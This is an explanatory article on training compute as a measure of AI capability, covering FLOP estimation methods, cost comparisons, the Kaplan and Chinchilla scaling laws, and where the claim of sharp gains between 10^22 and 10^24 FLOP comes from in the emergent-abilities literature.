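# Training compute as a measure of what AI models can do, and the claim of sharp gains between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP

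## What is training compute, and how is it counted?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second. The largest training runs of 2026 take close to 10^27 FLOP (a one followed by 27 zeros). Researchers, companies and governments treat training compute as a rough guide to what a model will be able to do, and many people repeat the more specific claim that performance rises sharply once training passes somewhere between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

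The claim concerns foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are language models such as OpenAI's GPT series. Such a model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, usually the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next token and the training program corrects the parameters according to the error. The loss is the average error on text outside the training data. Post-training covers everything developers do afterwards to improve the model's behaviour or skills. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Loss falls quite regularly as compute grows, and researchers describe this pattern with formulas called scaling laws, but benchmark scores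 change less regularly.

Training compute is attractive as a proxy for capability mainly because it can be estimated before training, from the size of the model and the amount of text the developer plans to use. Nobody can test what a model can do until it exists, and by then the developer has already spent the money. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that outsiders such as cloud providers may be able to check the figure without access to a developer's secrets. Compute also tracks cost, they note, so a rule based on it falls mostly on companies with a lot of money. They concede that the proxy is imperfect, since better methods keep getting more capability from the same number of operations, but they argue that the alternatives are worse before deployment.

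### Six operations per parameter per token

Most estimates rest on one short formula, which comes from following a single parameter through a single step of training.

In the forward pass, when the model computes its prediction, the computer multiplies a parameter *w* by its input *x* and adds the product to a running sum for the output, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the computer uses an error signal *g* arriving at the output to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. It multiplies *g* by *w* and adds the result to the signal that it sends back to earlier layers (two operations), and it multiplies *g* by *x* and adds the result to a tally of how *w* should change (two more). The total is six operations per parameter per token. The computer changes *w* only once per batch of many thousands of tokens, so the update adds very little computation per token.

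Multiply by the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, and the training compute C is approximately

C = 6ND

We can check this reasoning against models in which developers freeze some parameters, so that training doesn't change them. Erben and colleagues count four operations for each frozen parameter, because the computer still has to pass the error signal back through it but doesn't have to calculate how to change it.

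OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore C = 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the claimed range of sharp gains, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP.

D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an unnamed model trained 164 times over on 61 billion tokens, for a D of about 10 trillion. N should include only the parameters used to process a given token. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, most parameters are not used for any given token. DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 236 billion parameters, of which about 21 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens. The active count gives 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the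 full count by mistake would give 1.1 × 10^25 and put the model in a different class.

The formula also omits some arithmetic. Transformers, now the standard design for language models, contain a component called attention that relates each token to the others in the passage, and the arithmetic this requires grows with the length of the passage. For Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta, Erben and colleagues compared the short formula with a detailed count that includes attention. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

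The short formula can be further off for small models, in either direction. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, the nonprofit institute that keeps the main public database of training compute, counts the operations in the original 2017 transformer layer by layer and gets 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The short formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 when applied to all 213 million of that model's parameters and its 7.5 billion training tokens. Most of the excess comes from about 62 million parameters that form a lookup table for tokens, which the computer reads without doing arithmetic on them. Leaving them out lowers the formula's result to 6.8 × 10^18.

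### Counting from the hardware

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Training mostly uses graphics processing units (GPUs), and manufacturers publish their peak speeds. A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large runs.

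The two methods give similar totals for Llama 3.1 405B, a large and well-documented run. Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, at about 40% utilisation. The H100 peaks at 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. Multiplying these figures gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% more than the 3.8 × 10^25 from 6ND.

A much smaller model shows how the hardware method can go wrong. Among the examples in its guidelines, the European Commission includes a "Model H", a language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 H100-hours of training. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation:

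370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP

That would be twice the compute of GPT-3 for a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters. The Commission leaves the model unnamed, but the details match Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B* model card, where Meta lists 370,000 hours on the same chip, 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula gives

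6 × (1.23 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This is a tenth of the Commission's figure. Both results could be right only if Meta had trained on nearly 90 trillion tokens. It is far more likely that utilisation was about 5% rather than 50%.

Meta gives no breakdown of the GPU-hours, but a comparison with a larger model in the same family suggests that utilisation was low because of a large fixed overhead, during which the chips did little of the arithmetic that 6ND counts. Llama 3.2 3B has 3.21 billion parameters, 2.6 times as many as the smaller model, but took 460,000 GPU-hours, only 1.24 times as many. If arithmetic had filled the time, the hours should have grown roughly in proportion to the parameters. Assuming that both models processed the full 9 trillion tokens, a straight line through the two implies about 45,000 GPU-hours per billion parameters, plus about 314,000 that do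 not depend on size. The part that scales with size corresponds to 33% utilisation, which is ordinary. This evidence is only suggestive, because a straight line fits any two points.

The overhead may have come from the training recipe. Meta made these models by pruning (cutting down a larger model) and distillation (training the small model to match the output scores of larger ones, here Llama 3.1 8B and 70B). Handling a long list of target scores for every token could easily slow down a model this small. Running the larger models to produce those scores probably does not explain the gap, since Meta lists that work separately, at 86,000 GPU-hours for the whole family. Neither 6.6 × 10^22 nor 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP includes the compute Meta used to train the larger models.

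The tenfold gap is unusual. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods never differed by more than a factor of two, even with some inputs guessed. They recommend the hardware method to regulators because it works for any training technique and doesn't require a developer to reveal its model's design. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because utilisation is so often a guess. Both positions make sense because a developer can measure its own utilisation, while an outsider usually can't. The Commission was an outsider in the case of Model H, and the two methods put the model on opposite sides of 10^23 FLOP, the threshold the Commission uses as a first indication that a model is "general-purpose".

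### From 10^20 to 10^27

Amounts of training compute are easier to picture in dollars. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation, one dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP. A training run of 10^22 FLOP then costs about $14,000, and one of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million.

The table applies this price to a named model at each factor of ten in compute. The lower rows use the GPT-3 family because OpenAI trained its several sizes on the same 300 billion tokens and 6ND gives their compute directly. The figures for DeepSeek-V2, GPT-4 and Grok-3 (a model from Elon Musk's company xAI) come from Epoch AI.

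| Order of magnitude | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at the assumed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | GPT-3, 125-million-parameter version (2020) | 2.3 × 10^20 | $300 |
| 10^21 | GPT-3, 1.3-billion-parameter version (2020) | 2.3 × 10^21 | $3,300 |
| 10^22 | GPT-3, 13-billion-parameter version (2020) | 2.3 × 10^22 | $33,000 |
| 10^23 | GPT-3, full size (2020) | 3.15 × 10^23 | $440,000 |
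| 10^24 | DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 1.0 × 10^24 | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 | GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | $30 million |
| 10^26 | Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | $650 million |
| 10^27 | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10^27 | $1.4 billion |

The costs assume one fixed price per FLOP, so they are not what the developers paid. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on older chips that did far less per dollar, large companies often own their chips, and the figures leave out salaries and the experiments before the final run. Still, the costs are roughly the right size. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) uses cloud prices from December 2023 and estimates that a run of 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, while the fixed price used here gives $140,000. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch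 AI estimates that model's compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $50 million at the fixed price.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that its training took nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations, against 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10^19) for the first GPT in 2018. The hardware method makes this plausible. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Nvidia's Blackwell chips peak at roughly 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation would reach 10^27 FLOP in a little under four months. Leading runs normally last two to four months. The previous record appears to be xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch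 AI's estimate.

The range from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP is modest by 2026 standards. GPT-3, one of the largest training runs of its day, was in the upper half of that range. GPT-6 Astra used some 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would now be a thousandth the size of the largest. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

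### How far off the estimates may be

A developer can know its own compute quite precisely. The European Commission asks companies for estimates accurate to within 30%. Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate, because most leading developers no longer publish the size of their models, the amount of training data or the hours of chip time used. This was already a problem in April 2024, when Rahman and colleagues could confirm 81 models above 10^23 FLOP but could not tell whether another 86 belonged on the list, because their developers had released too little information.

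Epoch AI grades the training compute estimates in its database as "confident", "likely" or "speculative". These grades correspond to 90% confidence intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way. An estimate is "confident" if the developer reported the key facts, or if the only guess is the hardware utilisation of an ordinary language-model run. It drops a grade when something more basic is missing. For example, the developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported a week of training on one GPU but not the number format, which could change the estimate fourfold. Epoch's guide lists GPT-4 as "speculative" because the estimate depends on second-hand reports about chips and training time.

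Information about training compute is scarcer for the largest models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. It rated nine of the estimates as high-precision. For eight other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no number and inferred only that they probably exceeded the threshold.

When a model's training details are missing, Epoch sometimes estimates its compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the model's scores. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, was more than four times too high. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps, but the estimates assume that compute predicts capability, so a chart that includes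 them will show a tighter link between the two than the evidence supports. Epoch tells users to exclude them from any analysis of that link.

Training compute is easier to estimate for models between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP than for today's largest, because many of them are open, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, and their developers often publish the token count as well. But this range spans only a factor of 100. A model listed at 10^23 FLOP with the middle grade, which means the estimate is good to within a factor of 10 either way, could be anywhere from 10^22 to 10^24. Even the best grade leaves an uncertainty about half as wide as the range on a logarithmic scale.

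## How does a model's prediction error fall as training compute grows?

Pretraining directly reduces the loss, so the loss is the first place to look for a jump in performance between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that token a 50% chance, and 3.0 if it gave it a 5% chance. An average loss of 2.14 over a large body of unseen text means the model typically gives the right token a chance of about 12%. Some researchers quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.14 corresponds to a perplexity of 8.5, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 8.5 equally likely tokens.

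### Kaplan's straight lines

Scaling laws became central to the field in 2020, through a study that came mostly from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as nothing else was the bottleneck. In a power law, multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor, so the points fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Their law for compute, converted to FLOP, is

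L = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.05

Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%, whatever the starting point. The measured curve had one visible bump, at about 10^15 FLOP, where the best model changes from one layer to two. The range in which people now claim sharp gains starts at ten million times that much compute.

Kaplan and colleagues also varied the shape of their models while holding the number of parameters fixed, and the loss changed little. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers. This is part of the case for using compute as a proxy for capability, since total compute can only be informative if details such as model shape matter little.

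The study's most influential part was its advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. A developer can use the same amount of compute to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it, and the "compute-optimal" choice is the one with the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 and several of its successors, with 175 to 530 billion parameters, were all trained on about 300 billion tokens.

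### Chinchilla and the loss formula

Two years later, a team at DeepMind reached a different answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways. First they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Then they fixed nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the size of the model within each. Plotted against size, the loss at each budget forms a valley: a model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large sees too little text before the compute runs out. The third method was to fit one formula to all the results:

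L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are the same parameter and token counts as in 6ND. E is the irreducible loss, the error that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text for a finite number of steps. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. With the published value of α, 0.34, ten times as many parameters cut the second term by a little more than half.

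All three methods gave nearly equal growth in model size and training data, with the best N rising as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore roughly three times larger and trained on roughly three times as much text. In the first two methods, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on a large run. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and did better in 51 of them.

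Two other factors may have helped Chinchilla. It used a better optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into changes in the parameters), and because it trained on four times as much text, it was more likely to have seen some of the test passages. But the gains are large and broad, and model size cannot explain them because Chinchilla was the smaller model. The result also shows a limit of compute as a measure, since Chinchilla is clearly better than a model trained with about the same compute, well inside the claimed range.

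### Why the two studies disagreed

Developers wasted a lot of compute because of the gap between C^0.73 and C^0.50, so several groups looked for its cause. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate during a run, but Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so the shorter ones stopped before the rate had come down.

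The learning-rate schedule was not the main problem. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed one difference at a time, over more than 900 training runs. Kaplan's exponent was 0.88 before a correction for batch size, and they got 0.84 on their main dataset. Counting the arithmetic in the model's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Shortening the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lowered it to 0.60. Kaplan's warmup had lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which for some small models was longer than the best full run. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run lowered the exponent only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and optimiser settings for each model size, without any such schedule,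 gave 0.50.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team had excluded embedding parameters, which make up the lookup table for tokens. The table is a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but about half the total in a model with 10 million other parameters. When Pearce and Song applied the Chinchilla formula to models of Kaplan's sizes and excluded embeddings, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 without embeddings.

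The two explanations give different weights to the causes of the discrepancy, partly because they start from different versions of Kaplan's number. According to both, the errors were worst in small models and Hoffmann's answer was right. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the Chinchilla data was flawed too, because the reported parameter counts differ by up to 15% from those implied by the reported model designs. Refitting with each plausible set of counts still gave about 20 tokens per parameter. When they deliberately multiplied all the counts by a constant, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed flat as compute grew. Adding a constant to each count made the ratio change with compute, and leaving out embeddings is roughly an error of this second kind.

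Pearce and Song also resolved a conflict over how fast loss falls with compute. Kaplan's exponent was about 0.05 and the Chinchilla data give about 0.18, but Kaplan's applies to the whole loss and the other only to the part above the floor E. Over a short enough range of compute, a curve that levels off towards a floor looks like a power law without one. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) shows the error from extending such a power law too far. When fitted to small models, it predicted a loss 0.50 too low for a model with 12 billion parameters. Adding the floor cut the average error from 22% to 6%.

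### The best loss from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP

The formula can be applied to the range from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP once its constants are corrected. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that Hoffmann's third fit described them poorly. One reason was rounding: the paper gives β as 0.28 instead of the fitted value of 0.2849, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at a typical dataset size. The other was that the fitting program stopped too early, as one of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed. The program also produced error bars so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the original implied about 70, which conflicted with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself.

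| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published fit | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Corrected fit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |

To find the lowest loss that a budget can buy, replace D with C/6N and look for the N at which the loss is smallest. At that point αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, which means that 1% more parameters would help exactly as much as 1% more text. Putting this back into the formula leaves

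best loss = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

and K is a constant. The published fit gives γ = (0.34 × 0.28)/0.62 = 0.154. At 10^22 FLOP, for example, its best split is 5.2 billion parameters and 323 billion tokens, and the loss is 1.69 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 2.14. The "reducible" columns below show how much of the loss lies above the floor.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best loss, published fit | Reducible | Best loss, corrected fit | Reducible | Best split, corrected fit |
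|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.60 | 0.91 | 2.55 | 0.74 | 0.85 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 0.45 | 2.14 | 0.32 | 9 billion parameters, 184 billion tokens |
| 10^24 | 1.91 | 0.22 | 1.96 | 0.14 | 96 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens |
| 10^26 | 1.80 | 0.11 | 1.88 | 0.06 | 1 trillion parameters, 16 trillion tokens |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.49 in the published fit and by 0.44 in the corrected one. The factor is constant in both fits, with no change at 10^22 or 10^24 FLOP. Each hundredfold increase therefore lowers the loss by less than the one before, so any chart of the curve is steepest at its low-compute end. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, total loss falls by 0.23 in the published fit and 0.18 in the corrected one, less than half the fall between 10^20 and 10^22. In the published fit, the typical probability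 given to the correct token rises from 7% to 12% between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, and from 12% to 15% between 10^22 and 10^24.

The table cannot show whether real models improve smoothly between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, because it is calculated from a power law, which has no kinks. Both founding studies also fitted their curves almost entirely to runs below that range. Kaplan's largest model, at the standard length of training, took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Hoffmann's fixed budgets stopped at 3 × 10^21, and the team's only comparable runs at large scale were Gopher and Chinchilla, with no runs between them and the fixed budgets. Ruling out a jump would require measurements inside the range from a series of models trained the same way.

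Magic, a company that works on coding agents, trained models with a single recipe at about 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports their loss in bits per byte of text, which allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

| Unseen text | 10^21 | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.246 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.194 |
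| Research papers | 0.527 | 0.463 | 0.407 | 0.383 |
| Reasoning on maths problems | 0.890 | 0.770 | 0.647 | 0.587 |

On code and research papers, each tenfold increase in compute reduces error by less than the last. On maths, the fall from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP is slightly larger than the one before it (0.123 against 0.120), and the next is half that size. None of the curves shows a sharp improvement. With only four points each, they could miss a narrow wiggle, but a sharp improvement large enough to matter would be visible.

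The formula gives a much less certain estimate of how much further the loss can fall. Besiroglu and colleagues put a standard error of 0.03 on the floor E, and the reducible loss at 10^26 FLOP is only about twice that. Their estimate of the floor, 1.82, is higher than the loss of 1.80 that the published fit predicts at 10^26 FLOP. These constants are therefore too uncertain to show how close the largest models of 2026 are to a limit.

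### What the formula holds fixed

The table gives the lowest loss for each amount of compute. Real models often do worse because their developers chose a different split between model size and training data. With the corrected fit, Gopher's size penalty is 0.05 and its data penalty is 0.13, while Chinchilla's are both about 0.08. With the best split, DeepMind could have matched Gopher's loss using 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the compute it used.

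Gopher's split was a mistake, but many developers now deliberately depart from the optimum in the other direction, training a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B on as many as 7,300 tokens per parameter. For a model of that size trained on the same amount of text by the Chinchilla recipe, the corrected formula gives a loss of 2.19, which an optimal run could reach with about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Llama 3.2 1B used about 14 times that much compute. The factor of 14 is only a rough indication, because 7,300 tokens per parameter is far beyond the ratios in the original experiments and Meta used a different recipe. Still, two models trained with equal compute can differ in loss as much as two optimal models whose compute differs by a factor of ten.

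The constants also depend on the training recipe and the text used. Kaplan and colleagues noted that some of theirs depend on the vocabulary of tokens and so have no fundamental meaning. The exponents for the best split of compute between model size and training data may vary less, since Hoffmann's team found that both should grow in equal proportion on a web dataset and on computer code. But the loss at a given amount of compute can vary greatly with the recipe. Magic estimates that the recipes of four leading open models would need 29 to 48 times as much compute as its own to reach the same loss on code, and 15 to 127 times as much on maths problems. Any statement that models reach a certain loss at 10^23 FLOP therefore applies only to a particular recipe and date.

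The Chinchilla experiments never repeated their text. Extending the corrected fit to 10^27 FLOP gives a best split of 3.3 trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of new text. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) examine what to do when new text runs out. Their formula adds a penalty for overfitting, the tendency of a model to memorise text it sees many times, and a gain from combining several models. They found that with a fixed dataset, the best total number of parameters keeps growing with compute, whereas under Chinchilla's ratio it would stop. Their projection of some 7,000 times Chinchilla's parameter count at 10^29 FLOP is a long extrapolation. Their more modest finding is that loss can keep falling with compute on fixed data, given the right settings, so a shortage of text changes the curve but does not necessarily stop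 the improvement.

### Do the laws still hold?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the smooth shape, but the exact formula keeps changing. *Predictable Scale* (2025) proposes a formula called Farseer, in which size and data interact more flexibly. Farseer, fitted to small models, predicted the loss of a model with 25.1 billion parameters to within 0.47%. Its average error over all the test cases was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. On a loss of about 2, an error of 2.68% is about 0.05, more than half of the 0.08 by which the loss falls between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP in the corrected table.

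Most of this testing happens at small scale. The runs behind Farseer's fit go up to 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, according to *Skaling* (2026), which introduces another version of the formula. *Skaling* adds 134 runs below 10^21 and three long-range tests at around 10^22, which is the bottom of the claimed range and a hundred-thousandth of the largest training run of 2026. Small experiments can be informative, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that scaling laws appear even in models of a few million parameters if researchers tune each one carefully. Tuning matters because, in Porian's results, bad settings raised the loss of small models far more than that of large ones, which changes the slope of the fitted line. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that an error in the slope causes a larger forecast error the further the forecast extends, and that a change in the data or the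 optimiser can produce a different curve altogether.

Published studies are also hard to check against each other. Li and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*. Forty-five of them fitted power laws, and most left out details needed to reproduce their results. Almost no public data is available to fit for the largest models. OpenAI's loss curve, in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and Anthropic's, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), show that pretraining loss was still falling in late 2026. This is evidence against a plateau, but it cannot confirm a law relating loss to compute, because both curves plot loss against time and the training recipes changed along the way.

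Even a perfect law for loss would only partly settle the claim about performance, because loss is an average over every token in a body of text, including many that have nothing to do with solving a problem or writing a working program. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that while this average can follow a smooth curve, performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on a few. The smooth loss curve rules out a general jump in prediction between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but a particular ability could still appear abruptly somewhere along it.

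## Where does the range of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP come from?

The range most likely comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey by researchers at Google, DeepMind, Stanford and the University of North Carolina. The survey calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, and collects examples from published test results. On a chart of test score against training compute, scores for such an ability stay at the level of random guessing up to some point, then rise.

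For each ability in the survey, Wei and colleagues recorded the training compute of the smallest model that did clearly better than chance. They did not derive these figures from a scaling law. The figures have no error bars, and nobody can extrapolate from them. Wei and colleagues define emergent abilities as those that someone extrapolating scaling laws from small models would have missed, so the claim that scaling laws predict sharp gains between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP contradicts their definition.

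Performance on particular tasks can improve suddenly even when the loss curve is smooth, because the loss is an average. The Anthropic paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season.

### Twenty rows in the range

Wei and colleagues drew eight charts of tasks that models attempted with few-shot prompting. The prompt contains a few solved examples and then a new question, and the model gets no further training. The charts cover five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. Four more charts cover techniques for getting better answers out of a model. A technique counts as emergent if it has no effect, or does harm, until the model is large enough.

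The survey's main table lists these cases and others in 23 rows. One row refers to "many" tasks and gives no single figure. Of the other 22 rows, 20 give figures between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, ranging from 1.3 × 10^22 to 5.0 × 10^23. The table below groups the same 22 rows by model.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Model | Largest in its family? | What emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9 × 10^19 | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | No | Written working for 8-digit addition |
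| 1.3 × 10^22 | Gopher, 7.1 billion | No | Spotting toxic comments; checking facts against a supplied text |
| 1.4 × 10^22 | EleutherAI model, 6 billion | No | "Ask me anything" prompting |
| 2.3 × 10^22 | GPT-3, 13 billion | No | 3-digit addition and subtraction |
| 3.3 × 10^22 | T5, 11 billion | Yes | Retrieving documents from memory |
| 1.3 × 10^23 | LaMDA, 68 billion | No | Instruction following; chain of thought on maths problems; majority vote over several chains of thought |
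| 2.6 × 10^23 | Anthropic model, 52 billion | Yes | Judging whether its own answers are right |
| 2.9 × 10^23 | PaLM, 62 billion | No | Chain of thought on general questions and in several languages |
| 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3, 175 billion | Yes | 4- to 5-digit addition; MMLU average; directions in a text grid; two further forms of step-by-step prompting |
| 5.0 × 10^23 | Gopher, 280 billion | Yes | Truthful answers; 26 MMLU topics; learning from explanations |
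| 5.0 × 10^23 | Chinchilla, 70 billion | Yes | 30 MMLU topics |
| 2.5 × 10^24 | PaLM, 540 billion | Yes | Word in Context |

Grouped this way, the 20 rows look less like 20 separate findings. They come from only ten models, and five of the rows come from the largest GPT-3. MMLU, the exam-question benchmark, appears three times, and six rows involve some form of step-by-step prompting. In 11 rows, the ability first appeared in the largest model in its family, which was the last point at which anyone could have observed it.

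### Arithmetic, exam questions and written reasoning

Arithmetic is the example that later writers repeat most often. One of the survey's charts plots scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rise above chance at 13 billion parameters (2.3 × 10^22 FLOP). LaMDA models do the same at 68 billion parameters (1.3 × 10^23 FLOP). The compute threshold for this one test therefore differs almost sixfold between the two model families.

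For the GPT-3 case, Ganguli and colleagues give scores only for three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters get under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model gets 8%, and the full 175-billion-parameter model gets 80%. The compute listed in Wei's table is for the 13-billion-parameter model, but most of the improvement comes somewhere between that model and the full one.

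MMLU has four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%. According to Ganguli and colleagues, Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters stay below 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter model reaches 60%. GPT-3 follows the same pattern with a smaller rise. Wei and colleagues add Chinchilla and find that in all three families, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less do no better than guessing on average, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP do much better. They suggest that answering knowledge questions across many subjects might require passing such a threshold, at least for models that cannot look things up. This tentative suggestion is the closest they come to a general claim about scale.

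The survey also plots MMLU scores against perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the curves look much the same as those against compute. In the Gopher and Chinchilla families, models trained with more compute also predict text better, so these results cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better text prediction. The survey recommends treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables, including compute.

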